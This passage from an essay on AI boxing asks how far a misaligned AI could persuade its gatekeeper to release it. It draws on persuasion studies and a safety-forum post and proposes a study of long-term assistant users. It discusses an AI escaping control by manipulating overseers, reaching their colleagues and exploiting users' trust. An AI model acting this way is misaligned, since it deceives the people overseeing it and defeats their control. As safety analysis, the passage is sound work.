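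Tadepalli gives another reason why persuasion is easier for the AI in experiments, and this one still applies when the AI is boxed. People who volunteer to discuss a topic probably don't hold very strong beliefs about it, and they tend to treat the AI as a trusted source. A gatekeeper has a firm duty and strong reasons to distrust the AI. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT argued with Americans about economic misconceptions, and it persuaded them less when they had learned that it might be biased against their party. A gatekeeper would start with the far more serious suspicion that the AI might be trying to escape. The laboratory can also limit how much its gatekeepers have to listen, through refusal policies or by requiring several people to agree to any release.

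*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a discussion on an AI safety forum, includes the argument that a powerful misaligned AI could influence a person's close allies and almost everything they read. People have often kept false beliefs when trusted, intelligent people around them shared those beliefs. A boxed AI can't surround its gatekeeper in this way unless it can also reach the gatekeeper's colleagues. The box guarantees the AI an audience, but it removes some of the AI's most powerful means of persuasion.

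The field evidence also leaves out the situation most like the gatekeeper's. Tadepalli looked at politics and social media, where most contacts are brief and unwanted. Many people now talk with an AI every day because they find it useful, and some have done so for years. Such an AI has its user's attention and trust, can renew an effect that would otherwise fade over months, and may build a far richer profile of the user than any experiment has provided. Researchers could compare long-term users whose assistants remember them with those whose assistants start afresh each day, and test which group is easier to persuade to do something they had firmly decided against.
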